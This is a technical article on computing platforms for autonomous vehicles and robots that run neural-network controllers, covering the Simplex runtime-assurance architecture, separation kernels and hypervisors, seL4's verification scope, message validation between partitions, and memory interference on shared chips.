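# Computing Platforms for Safe, Secure and Resilient Autonomous Systems: Partitioning, Runtime Monitoring and Fallback Control

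## What does a computing platform have to guarantee before a learned controller can run a machine?

The computing platform of an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot consists of the processors, memory, accelerator chips and operating systems beneath its driving software, and the links that bring sensor readings in and carry motor commands out. In a growing number of these machines, a neural network produces the commands or the picture of the surroundings on which they depend. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and proving what a large one will do is mostly infeasible. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report that verifying such models directly raises severe problems of scale and of defining what "correct" means. People who want to use one in a moving machine therefore work on the rest of the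 system. They call this approach runtime assurance, which means enforcing safety during operation instead of proving the complex component safe beforehand.

### A rover in a corridor

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot, similar to an office delivery rover, that shows the problem at a small scale. The robot drives along about 20 metres of laboratory corridor, which is two metres wide and has two turns and a few obstacles. Ten times a second, a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scans the space in front. Software reduces each scan to three distances (straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side), and a small neural network converts these into a forward speed and a turning rate, which the motors carry out. All of this has to happen within 100 milliseconds, before the next scan arrives.

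The robot keeps rolling while the software computes. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write the stopping distance as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ the hardest possible braking and $L$ the delay between sensing and acting. The brakes determine the first term and the computer the second. At the robot's top speed of about 3 metres per second, each 100 milliseconds of delay costs another 30 centimetres of corridor.

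### How the network endangers the loop

The network in this loop is the learned controller, the high-performance component that normally drives the machine but is not trusted to be safe. The obvious danger is a wrong output, which can occur when the network meets situations outside the range it was trained on. When Nesti and colleagues doubled their network's speed commands, the robot began to weave from side to side, probably because the training had never included such speeds. People can also cause errors deliberately. Changes to an image too small for a human to notice can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence, and printed patches or 3D-printed objects can do the same in the physical world. A high confidence score is therefore weak evidence that an output is correct.

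An attacker can change how a machine behaves without altering its neural network. Deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are large bodies of code that depend on many third-party libraries and run on a full operating system such as Linux, and their developers did not follow the practices used for safety-critical software. Each of these parts is a possible way in, and together they form the system's attack surface. Someone who gets in can replace the network's speed command before it reaches the motors.

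Timing is easier to overlook. Designers of frameworks and accelerators optimise for the average case, but a control loop depends on the worst case. Execution time varies strongly with the number of objects, the density of lidar points and the complexity of the scene, according to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), so the computer slows down at a crowded junction, where it needs to react quickly. Running several networks on one graphics processor makes delays worse because the processor cannot interrupt a job it has started, leaving urgent work to wait behind less urgent work. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) reports a combined delay much larger than the variations in the separate networks would suggest.

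*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) reports a mean latency of 296 milliseconds for one driving computer, measured in stationary and predefined scenarios, but gives no strict upper bound. Models that generate a chain of reasoning before they plan a path are about ten times slower. *FactorDrive* (2026) averages 3.46 seconds per decision on an H100, a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 km/h covers 48 metres in that time. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten the delay, but probably not by the factor of 35 needed for a 100-millisecond loop.

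Weng and Yun tested how much delay a camera-driven network could tolerate by adding artificial delay in CARLA, a driving simulator. With delays up to 100 milliseconds, the network completed more than 90% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds collisions rose sharply, and at 200 it completed under 9% of routes and collided in at least 83% of runs. Each setting had only a dozen runs, and the longer delays also came with less frequent commands, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of delay and command frequency. A sharp decline in performance beyond some delay seems plausible, but the 150-millisecond figure should not be assumed to hold for other machines.

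### Safety, faults and failures

Safety means that the machine does not injure people or damage things. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) defines safety in terms of three kinds of states. Mishap states involve injury or damage, operational states are the ones the job requires, and hazardous states are all the others. For the rover, touching the wall is a mishap, and driving fast near it is a hazardous state. Security means protecting the machine from deliberate attempts to alter or stop it.

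A failure occurs when a component stops doing what it should. A fault is the cause, such as a flipped memory bit, a worn cable or a programming mistake. Engineers now commonly count a successful intrusion as a deliberate fault, which lets them handle attacks and breakdowns within one design. Resilience is the ability to adapt to a fault and keep working, perhaps in a reduced way. LIMSWiki's *Fault tolerance* reserves "fault tolerance" for the stricter case in which users notice nothing, though the boundary is loose in practice.

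A deadline is the time by which a result must arrive to be useful, so even a perfect steering command is a fault if it arrives late. A component's criticality level is based on how much harm the component could do, and it determines how rigorously developers must work. DO-178B, a standard for avionics software, defines levels from A, the highest, downwards. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha describes an aircraft autopilot that meets Level A but is steered by a flight guidance system too complex to meet any level above C. The combination must still meet Level A.

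What a machine must do after a fault depends on where it is. A fail-safe system may stop working once it reaches a safe state, and a rover standing still in a corridor is usually in one. An aircraft can't stop safely in mid-air, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. The two categories overlap, because even the rover's brakes must keep working until its wheels stop turning.

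### The Simplex architecture

The standard answer to the autopilot puzzle is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The learned controller normally drives the machine. A safe controller, simple enough for engineers to verify over a stated range of conditions, can take over from it. A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and determines whether the learned controller may stay in charge. In the corridor robot, the safe controller caps the speed as obstacles get closer and finally stops the wheels. It runs alongside the monitor on the side of the platform that controls the lidar and motors, while the network can only propose commands.

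Lui Sha and his co-authors, then at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, came up with the original design because they were worried about factories whose managers were afraid to update their software. It did not involve neural networks. They describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production, and the technician who wrote that code had left. Redundant computers with majority voting did not help, because of what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement, but if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new code makes the whole system fail.

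Their solution was to monitor the state of the process instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both satisfy the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. New code could then run a live process while trusted code watched the state of that process, ready to take back control. In their demonstration, a computer kept an inverted pendulum balanced while members of the audience edited the running control program and inserted whatever bugs they liked. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a deposition process in chip manufacturing.

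The scheme works for a neural network much as it does for an untested upgrade, because it never depended on knowing what was inside the suspect component. The runtime layer that Zheng and colleagues propose for vehicles and robots built around foundation models (large general-purpose networks) is still a Simplex architecture. But the 1995 design expected engineers to relax the checks as they came to trust a new component, and they may never gain that trust in a network that nobody can verify, so the monitor has to be good enough to stay for the life of the machine.

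### Why a simple core matters more than diversity

Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 article, and Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on that article, lays out the steps. The rival idea was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computers take a majority vote. Sha starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, extra effort removes bugs at a diminishing rate, and budgets are finite. A formula that satisfies them gives the probability of running for a time $t$ without failure as

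$$R = e^{-kCt/E}$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the program, $E$ the effort its developers spend on it and $k$ a constant.

With $k$, $C$ and $t$ set to 1 and 10 units of effort, a single program has a reliability of 0.905. If three teams split that effort, each version's reliability drops to 0.741, and the chance that at least two of the three are right is 0.833, which is worse than the single program. Foo concludes in the slides that one version does better "nearly all the time", but under the same formula this holds only for modest budgets. The three versions overtake the single program at about 22 units of effort, where its reliability is near 0.96, and aircraft controls have to be far more reliable than that. The better objection to voting is that the calculation assumes the versions fail independently. In experiments, separate teams have produced many similar faults, often because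 they worked from the same flawed specification.

Sha's own proposal does much better in the model. A check examines each result, and a second program takes over when the first one fails the check. Two equally complex programs with 5 units of effort each reach a reliability of 0.967. If the second program is a tenth as complex, the pair reaches 0.996 with the same effort, or about one-ninth as many failures. The gain comes from the simplicity of the backup and from assuming that the check is perfect, which Sha admits is hard to achieve.

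When the task is sorting a list, the check can be perfect. Suppose we have bubble sort, which is slow but easy to verify, and a much faster sorter that nobody has managed to verify. Sha puts the two in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that cannot access each other's memory. The fast sorter can rearrange the list only through a small verified program that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. Without this restriction, a faulty sorter could return an ordered list of the wrong items. When the fast sorter finishes, the small program goes through the list once to check the order. If the check fails or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast sorter does, and usually quick. In an exam version from a University of Illinois course, a student who knows bubble sort and has a 50% chance of getting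 quicksort right can combine the two to guarantee a B and have a 50% chance of an A.

Steering a machine is harder, because no quick test can show whether "turn left at this rate" is the correct command. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the safe controller could still recover the machine after the command is carried out. It rejects the command if recovery might not be possible and otherwise allows it, even though the command may not be the correct one. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise.

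### What the platform has to provide

Sha names three conditions for this to work, and they concern the platform more than the controllers. The first is isolation, which means that faults in the untrusted software must not corrupt the monitor or the safe controller. On an ordinary computer, a program that leaks memory can crash other programs, and a backup is useless if it crashes along with the controller it backs up. The corridor robot relies on a hypervisor, a thin software layer that runs several operating systems on one chip and keeps them apart. It gives each side a partition with its own processor cores, memory and ports.

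The second condition is bounded timing. The monitor and the safe controller must meet their deadline on every cycle, however heavily the network is using the shared memory, or a correct decision to brake will come too late. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* likewise requires a guarantee that the fail-safe mechanism will execute. The learned controller needs no such guarantee because, as with the fast sorter, a timer that detects when it is late is enough. This is a large part of the scheme's appeal.

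The third guarantee is fault tolerance, since two partitions on one chip still share a power supply. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives the example of two aircraft engines that depend on one fuel pump. It also warns about faults that go unnoticed until a second one occurs, and a safe controller that sits idle for months is a likely place for such a fault. Physical damage such as a jammed wheel also changes how the machine moves, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha caution in *RSimplex* that a safe controller designed for the undamaged machine may then no longer work.

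Isolation that contains accidental faults may not stop an intruder, who will look for any path the designers left open. The platform therefore has to protect the integrity of the monitor's code, its thresholds, its sensor data and the switch. If an intruder can set the distance threshold for an emergency stop to an unsafe value, or feed the monitor an old lidar scan, the rover can hit a wall while every safety function appears to be working. Nesti and colleagues kept the safe partition off the internet and gave access only to the neural network's partition.

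The remaining requirements, including a sound switching rule, come from the move from lists to machines. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car is safe at that instant but not a second later. If the system waits until contact, or close to it, before switching to the safe controller, that controller cannot keep the car safe. The system has to switch while the machine is still in the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the safe controller can keep it safe. Control theory can be used to compute this set for simple machines.

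Even a sound rule needs adequate detection, because the rule refers to the machine's true state and the monitor has only sensor readings. Crenshaw notes that the early pendulum prototype could not have survived a corrupt sensor. A monitor can also stop the machine when there is no danger. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones of their robot's monitor smaller than caution would suggest, because larger ones would have triggered many needless stops in a two-metre corridor. This was acceptable because the robot's normal speed under the network never exceeded 1 metre per second. A faster robot in the same corridor would have either scraped the walls or stopped every few metres.

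Last, the platform needs a workable fallback for when the learned controller is disconnected. The sorting example overstates how much a fallback achieves, because bubble sort finishes the job, whereas the robot's safe controller halts the machine and waits for a person to acknowledge the stop. Stopping is tolerable in a corridor but much less so in a motorway lane. Crenshaw says Simplex applies only where engineers can separate desirable features from the minimal set that keeps the machine safe, and she calls it useless for problems without that division.

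## How does partitioning keep an untrusted controller away from the safety functions?

The simplest way to isolate the safe controller from the learned one is to run them on separate computers joined by a cable, as many research robots do. A fault in one computer can then reach the other only through the cable. But a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption, which may be too much for a small robot or drone. Designers therefore increasingly put both controllers on one chip, in separate partitions.

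### Rushby's separation kernel

Partitioning comes from military computing. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and the secure kernels of the 1970s enforced one secrecy policy across the whole machine. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, pointed out that ordinary functions needed exemptions from this policy. A print spooler had to read files at every level of classification and delete them after printing. The policy forbade this, so the spooler ran as a "trusted process" that was allowed to break it. Developers then had to verify the trusted processes as well as the kernel, but nobody had worked out what to prove about them.

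Rushby proposed designing the system as if it were a set of separate machines, each with one job, connected by a few known communication lines. A kernel, which he called a separation kernel, then reproduces that arrangement on a single processor so that the software in each partition cannot distinguish it from separate machines. The kernel has no policy of its own, and a component on the line between two partitions enforces any rule about what may pass between them.

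Rushby's example was an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. Software on the computer's side handles secret text, and software on the network's side should receive that text only in encrypted form. The two sides also have to exchange packet headers, which travel unencrypted along a bypass. The software handling the secret text was too large to verify, so Rushby put a small "censor" on the bypass to check that the traffic looked like headers. This is close to the design of the corridor robot, which has a neural network in place of the unverified software and a motor command in place of the header.

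The hard part is proving that no other line exists. Rushby's method is to cut the lines that do. Two partitions communicate in software through some shared object, which one writes and the other reads. If each gets its own private copy instead, the line is cut, and if the partitions are then completely isolated, that object was the only connection. For two partitions, red and black, the core of the proof is a pair of equations. Let $s$ be the state of the whole machine, $R(s)$ and $B(s)$ the parts of it visible to red and black, and $f$ an operation that the machine performs for red. Then

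$$R(f(s)) = f_R(R(s)), \qquad B(f(s)) = B(s)$$

where $f_R$ is the same operation on a private machine belonging to red. The left equation means that red gets the result it would get if it were alone, and the right one that black observes no change. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

These conditions do not limit how long red may keep the processor. Rushby's example kernel did no scheduling, so each partition ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. Rushby considered this a matter of reliability, not security, which was reasonable for an encryption box. But in a vehicle, a network that never gave up the processor would disable the brakes as effectively as one that overwrote the braking code.

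### Memory, devices and messages

Separation starts with the memory management unit, a circuit that checks every memory access the processor makes. It holds a table of the addresses each partition may use, and only the kernel can change the table. An access outside the table fails and returns control to the kernel. On most chips, programs operate devices by reading and writing special memory addresses, so the same circuit also controls which devices each partition can use.

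The processor's memory management unit does not check memory accesses by devices. Network cards, cameras and graphics processors copy data straight into memory without involving the processor (direct memory access), so a network card with a wrong address in its settings could write over the safe controller. Rushby's example kernel solved this by banning direct memory access, but a machine that handles camera images at full speed can hardly do without it. Modern chips add an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which applies a similar table to each device. Software in the learned controller's partition can then program its graphics processor in any way, and any transfer aimed outside that partition's memory fails. On a chip without an IOMMU, according to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, engineers have to trust the hardware and driver of every device capable of such transfers.

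The next step is to assign processor cores and devices permanently. In their pendulum experiment, Nesti and colleagues gave three virtual processors and 2 GB of memory to the Linux partition with the neural network, and one virtual processor and 256 MB to the safe partition. On their rover, each partition owns one Ethernet port and one USB port. Fixed assignment wastes some capacity, since an idle core in one partition cannot run work from another, but it leaves the hypervisor with little to do while the machine is moving.

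The partitions still need to exchange data, usually through a one-way memory buffer that one partition can write and the other can only read. Traffic in both directions needs two buffers. For control, each new message should replace the last, so that the buffer holds only the latest value. In a queue, old commands would pile up behind a slow reader, and the robot would follow commands computed for an earlier position. The reader could also catch a message halfway through an update and combine the speed from one command with the turning rate from the next. The rover's hypervisor uses a cyclic buffer with separate write and read positions, so the sender can fill one place while the receiver reads another.

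### Dividing time with ARINC 653

ARINC 653, a specification for avionics operating systems, fills the gap that Rushby's kernel left. Each partition gets its own memory and also fixed slots in a schedule that repeats forever. When a slot ends, the operating system takes the processor away whether or not the partition has finished. Suppose one core runs this 20-millisecond frame:

| Time in the frame | Partition that owns the processor |
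|---|---|
| 0–4 ms | Monitor and safe controller |
| 4–14 ms | Learned controller |
| 14–20 ms | Communications and logging |

The safety task reads the latest lidar distances at the start of its slot and needs up to 3 milliseconds to respond. In the worst case, a new reading arrives just after the task has read the old one. The new reading waits 20 milliseconds for the next slot, and the response comes 3 milliseconds later. For any task that fits within its slot, the longest response time is

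$$T_{\max} = P + C$$

where $P$ is the interval between the starts of its slots and $C$ its longest computing time. Here that makes 23 milliseconds, in which a rover moving at 3 metres per second covers about 7 centimetres.

Splitting the slot into two of 2 milliseconds each, 10 milliseconds apart, would make the worst-case response slower. The 3-millisecond task would no longer fit in one slot, so it would run for 2 milliseconds, wait 8 milliseconds for the next slot and finish 11 milliseconds after it started. If it still read its input once per frame, the worst case would rise to 31 milliseconds. Two slots of 3 milliseconds, with a fresh reading in each, would reduce it to 13 milliseconds, but the safety partition would then use 30% of the processor instead of 20%.

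The 23-millisecond bound holds even if the learned controller is stuck in an endless loop, provided that the computing time never exceeds 3 milliseconds. This is hard to establish when partitions share caches and memory. The drawback is wasted time, because if the safety task finishes in 1 millisecond, the learned controller does not get the other 3.

One alternative is to give the safety functions their own core, as the rover does, so that they never wait for a slot. Another is to give tasks time budgets. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes budgets in the small kernel of that name, which Heiser helped develop. In its example, a control loop runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of computing. If the loop always had priority, the machine could lose network packets while it ran. seL4 can instead let the network driver interrupt the loop for up to 2 microseconds in every 10. The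 driver then takes at most a fifth of the processor's time, and the loop finishes within about 25 milliseconds, ignoring the time spent switching.

### Choosing between a kernel, a hypervisor and two computers

A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware and gives each partition a virtual machine complete enough to run an ordinary operating system. A separation kernel only has to isolate the partitions and carry their messages, without imitating the hardware. The categories overlap, because seL4 can also host virtual machines. It runs a separate copy of the software that imitates the hardware for each virtual machine, outside the kernel, so a bug in one copy does not break the isolation of the others. Most learned controllers need Linux for their frameworks and drivers, so a design based on a separation kernel will usually include a virtual machine.

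| | Separation kernel | Type-1 hypervisor | Separate computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code trusted for isolation | Small; 10,000–12,000 lines for seL4 | Usually small, but larger if device emulation runs inside it | No shared kernel, only the software that handles the link |
| Cost and weight | One board | One board | Two boards, plus cabling and power |
| Shared failure points | Kernel, chip, clock, power supply | Hypervisor, chip, clock, power supply | Whatever the boards have in common, often the power supply |

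The amount of trusted code matters because code contains bugs. Heiser uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which implies thousands in a mainstream operating system and perhaps 10 to 30 in an unverified kernel the size of seL4. Small size alone does not make a kernel secure. Heiser notes that the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities.

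The table also leaves out the software inside the safe partition, which the safety functions depend on just as much. The pendulum's safe partition ran Erika3, a real-time operating system. The rover's ran a stripped-down version of Ubuntu Linux, because Nesti and colleagues wanted to use existing lidar drivers and the ROS 2 robotics software. The hypervisor protected this copy of Linux from the neural network's copy, but the safe copy could still fail because of its own bugs. The hypervisor's line count would therefore be a poor measure of how much unverified code the rover depends on to avoid hitting the wall.

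Separate computers have fewer shared failure points, since one cracked chip cannot disable both. Rushby also thought them practical for some systems, and preferred a single processor mainly when a system had many components for its size. Weight probably decides the choice more often than the quality of the kernel does, since a small drone often can't carry the second computer that a car usually can.

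### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 has the strongest evidence of any kernel that it isolates its partitions. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proof rules out crashes, buffer overflows and many other common errors in the code it covers.

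Functional correctness would be of little use if the specification allowed one partition to overwrite another. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes further proofs that a program cannot modify data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn their information without permission (confidentiality). Integrity and availability matter most for a safe controller. On some processors, a binary proof also shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

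Each proof applies to particular processors and settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and the more recent announcements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* together give this position for 2026:

| Processor and board | Can host virtual machines | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary code, system set-up |
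| 32-bit Arm, Tegra K1 and Exynos 5 | Yes | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm, Jetson TX2 | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | No | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Functional correctness |

The Jetson TX2 is the most relevant entry, because it is an Nvidia board with a graphics processor that can run neural networks. But an autonomous machine would typically need several cores, virtual machines, time budgets and an IOMMU together, and no completed proof covers that combination. All the proofs apply to a single core, the proof for time budgets on 64-bit Arm is still in progress, and no verified configuration includes the IOMMU. An engineer who runs seL4 on every core of a Jetson is therefore using a version closely related to the verified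 kernel but not itself verified. The Foundation reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but it has found some in the unverified multicore version and x86 support for virtual machines.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which the proofs also rest. The hardware must work correctly, and so must about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines of boot code, which set up the kernel before the proofs apply. Devices with direct memory access must be absent or behave correctly. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program could still infer something about another program from how long its own operations take.

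A bug fixed in July 2026 shows how such an assumption can fail. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program on 32-bit Arm could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The bug was present in every earlier version, including verified ones. It did not contradict the proof, which assumes that cache maintenance works. The practical danger was probably small, because the program would have needed broad authority over memory, which the Foundation's two frameworks for building fixed systems do not grant. Still, a kernel crash stops the safe controller along with the learned one, which partitioning is meant to prevent. The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

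An engineer can still configure the system badly. The integrity proof holds only if isolated partitions have no write access to each other's memory, and someone has to set that up. The Foundation provides a language for describing what each partition may access and, for some configurations, a verified program that sets up the system from that description. If the description gives the wrong partition access to the motors, the kernel will let that partition control them.

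### Following one motor command

Suppose the rover's neural network produces a command for 0.8 metres per second and a slight left turn. The motors are connected to a USB port that belongs to the safe partition, so the network's partition cannot send them anything directly. Instead, the network's partition writes the speed and turn values into its outgoing buffer, and the safe partition reads them.

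The receiver should first copy the message into its own memory, because a compromised sender could otherwise change the numbers after the check and before the motors receive them. It should then check that both numbers lie within the allowed limits. This check can miss NaN ("not a number"), the special value that floating-point arithmetic uses for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects a speed only if it is greater than the limit will let NaN through.

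A command can also be within range but out of date. The receiver can't rely on the sender's timestamp, because an untrusted program can write any time there. It is better for the safe partition to number each lidar scan it sends, record the time on its own clock and require the command to include the same number. If scan 481 went out 70 milliseconds ago, a reply carrying that number was written within the last 70 milliseconds. This check detects late commands from a slow controller, but a malicious controller could attach the new number to an old command.

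The receiver also accepts a command only if its sequence number is higher than the last one. Without this check, a crashed program could keep driving the rover, because its final command would still be in the buffer. Nesti and colleagues use a similar freshness check on the pendulum. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor looks for a new message from the neural network's partition. If there is none when one is due, Linux has missed its deadline.

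The monitor still decides whether the turn is safe. Rushby and Randell (1983) argue that separating components and controlling what passes between them require different mechanisms. The kernel gives commands only one route to the motors, and the receiving program checks the commands it receives. An engineer can then lower the rover's speed limit without changing the kernel.

The safe partition must not wait for a missing command. If it reads the buffer and finds an old number, it sends the safe controller's command to the motors in the same cycle. Because brief delays are common on Linux, a designer might prefer to tolerate one missed message and repeat the previous command. The monitor's safety margin must then include the extra 30 centimetres the rover travels in that cycle at top speed. Too many messages do no harm as long as the receiver reads on its own schedule, because each one replaces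 the last. If every message interrupted the receiver, a faulty sender could use up the receiver's processor time. The hypervisor can meanwhile shut down the failed virtual machine and restore a trusted copy without cooperation from the software inside.

### Why the safe side must own its sensors and actuators

Now suppose an engineer connects the lidar to the neural network's partition, because that partition runs a full version of Linux with better drivers, and has it forward the distances to the monitor. The memory protection still works and every proof about the kernel still holds. But if the Linux partition has malfunctioned, or an intruder controls it, it can keep forwarding the same scan of an empty corridor, and the monitor will not intervene. Sequence numbers do not help, because the faulty partition can put new numbers on old scans.

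Giving the untrusted controller sole access to the motors is just as bad. The safe controller might detect the wall in time and issue a stop command, but the command would have to pass through the software it was meant to override.

Nesti and colleagues avoided both mistakes. On the pendulum, the Linux partition has no direct access to any device in the control loop. On the rover, it owns the camera, which is harmless because neither the monitor nor the safe controller uses it. The safe partition therefore has to run the lidar driver and process the scans, and the network receives only the lidar data that the safe partition passes on.

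This gets harder when both sides need the same complicated sensor. If a car's monitor relies on camera images, the camera driver and some image processing have to move into the safe partition, which adds to the code that must be verified. A purpose-built driver can keep the addition small. Heiser compares a 569-line Ethernet driver, written for an operating system based on seL4, with a 4,775-line Linux driver for the same hardware. Running the Linux driver in its own virtual machine would protect the rest of the system, but Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices because each reading would still depend on so much code. The other option is to buy a second, simpler sensor for the monitor alone.

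The wiring can also give a partition access to devices that the design assigns to another. Many vehicles and robots, including the rover, control their motors over a CAN bus, a shared cable on which any connected device can transmit. If each partition has its own port but both ports lead to the same bus, the learned controller's partition can send motor commands directly, bypassing every check. Power and reset lines can cause the same problem, since a partition that controls them can switch off the lidar instead of falsifying its data.

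## Can safety functions meet their deadlines on a chip shared with neural networks?

The 23-millisecond worst case in the schedule above holds only if the safety task never needs more than 3 milliseconds of computing. On a chip that also runs a neural network, the task can take longer because all partitions share caches, buses and memory chips, and the memory management unit does not limit how often each partition accesses its memory. Fixed time slots don't prevent this, because the other cores and the graphics processor keep running during the safety task's slot. Engineers call this delay "interference".

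*PairSight* (2026) gives a simple approximation for jobs on a graphics processor, and the same accounting works for an ordinary processor core:

$$T \approx T_{\text{compute}} + N_{\text{miss}}\,(L_{\text{base}} + Q_{\text{shared}})$$

Here $T$ is the running time, $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of times the task accesses the shared cache or memory, $L_{\text{base}}$ is the time each access takes without other traffic, and $Q_{\text{shared}}$ is the extra wait per access that other traffic causes. Suppose the safety task has a 4-millisecond slot. It computes for 2 milliseconds and makes 10,000 accesses of 100 nanoseconds each, so it takes 3 milliseconds. If the neural network's traffic adds 200 nanoseconds to every access, the task takes 5 milliseconds and overruns its slot, even though its own code has no fault.

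### Where a memory request waits

Suppose the safe controller needs the latest distance to the wall. Its core first checks its private caches. If the value is not there, the request goes to a larger cache that several cores share. Another core may have pushed the value out of that cache by loading its own data. The shared cache can also track only a limited number of unfinished requests, so if other cores have reached that limit, the controller's request has to wait before it can leave the cache.

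The request then crosses the chip's internal bus to the memory controller and joins a queue. Controllers usually start with the requests that memory can answer quickly, even if others arrived earlier, because this lets them move more data. They also hold writes and send them in large batches, because the memory bus loses time whenever it switches between reads and writes. A read that arrives just as a batch starts may have to wait for much of the batch to finish.

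The last wait is in the memory itself, which is divided into banks. Each bank stores data in rows and can have only one row open at a time. A request for the open row is quick. For any other row, the bank has to close the open row and open the requested one, which it can do only about once every 45 to 65 nanoseconds. Different banks can work in parallel.

Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* that the pattern of competing traffic can matter more than its volume. In their example, a program sends one request to each of eight memory banks and normally has all the answers after one unit of time. If another program also sends one request to each bank, the first program finishes at most one unit later. If the other program sends all eight requests to the same bank, the first program can finish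 eight units late because it has to wait for that bank's answer.

The peak speed on a data sheet is a poor guide for this reason. Each request moves 64 bytes, so when every request needs a new row in the same bank, memory can deliver only

$$BW_g = \frac{64 \text{ bytes}}{t_{RC}}$$

where $t_{RC}$ is the minimum time between two such requests. At 60 nanoseconds, this guaranteed bandwidth is 1,067 MB/s. Sullivan and colleagues measured 1,042 MB/s on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer board for robots with a peak of 204.8 GB/s, or about 200 times as much. Newer memory reaches higher peaks mainly by having more banks, while the time each bank needs has hardly changed.

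### Measured slowdowns

Three groups have recently measured interference on current hardware. Sullivan and colleagues looked for the traffic that caused the most interference of any they could generate. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, ran image-processing programs alongside a core that only accessed memory. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, ran typical robot software alongside a language model.

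| Board | Task measured | Competing work | Worst slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Synthetic program reading a large array | Three cores writing to one memory bank | 88 times |
| Rockchip RK3568 | Finding stable regions in an image | One core writing long blocks of memory | 6.2 times |
| Rockchip RK3588 | Finding stable regions in an image | One core modifying memory | Under 1.5 times |
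| Nvidia DGX Spark | Robot tasks such as obstacle maps and stereo vision | Language model on the graphics processor | 2.5 times |

The factor of 88 comes from a deliberate attack on a program that fetches almost all its data from memory. A neural network is unlikely to produce such traffic by accident, but an intruder who controls its partition might. The attacking cores wrote less than 440 MB/s, so a monitor that detected only heavy traffic would have missed them.

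The DGX Spark result is closer to what would happen on an autonomous machine. The Spark is a small desktop computer, but its processor cores and graphics processor share one memory, as they do on Jetson boards, and its peak bandwidth of 273 GB/s matches that of the newer Jetson Thor. When Zhang and Ma repeated the test on a server whose graphics processor has its own memory, the robot tasks did not slow down. On the Spark, the tasks had deadlines between 45 and 70 milliseconds. A task that needs 30 milliseconds by itself would take 75 at the worst slowdown, which is longer than any of those deadlines.

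### Dividing the caches and memory banks

One countermeasure, page colouring, gives each partition its own share of the cache. A cache uses some bits of an address to select a set, a small group of slots where the data may go. Operating systems hand out memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and can choose which physical page a program gets. If some of the bits that select the set lie above the page boundary, the choice of page also determines which part of the cache the program's data can occupy.

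On AMD's ZCU102 board, the shared cache holds 1 MB in 1,024 sets. Bits 6 to 15 of the address select the set, and bits 0 to 11 give the position within a page. The operating system can therefore set bits 12 to 15 by choosing the page, which divides the cache into 16 "colours" of 64 KB each. A hypervisor can give the safe partition pages of four colours and Linux pages of the other twelve, so that neither can push the other's data out of the cache. This requires no changes to Linux, but a partition with a quarter of the colours gets only a quarter of main memory.

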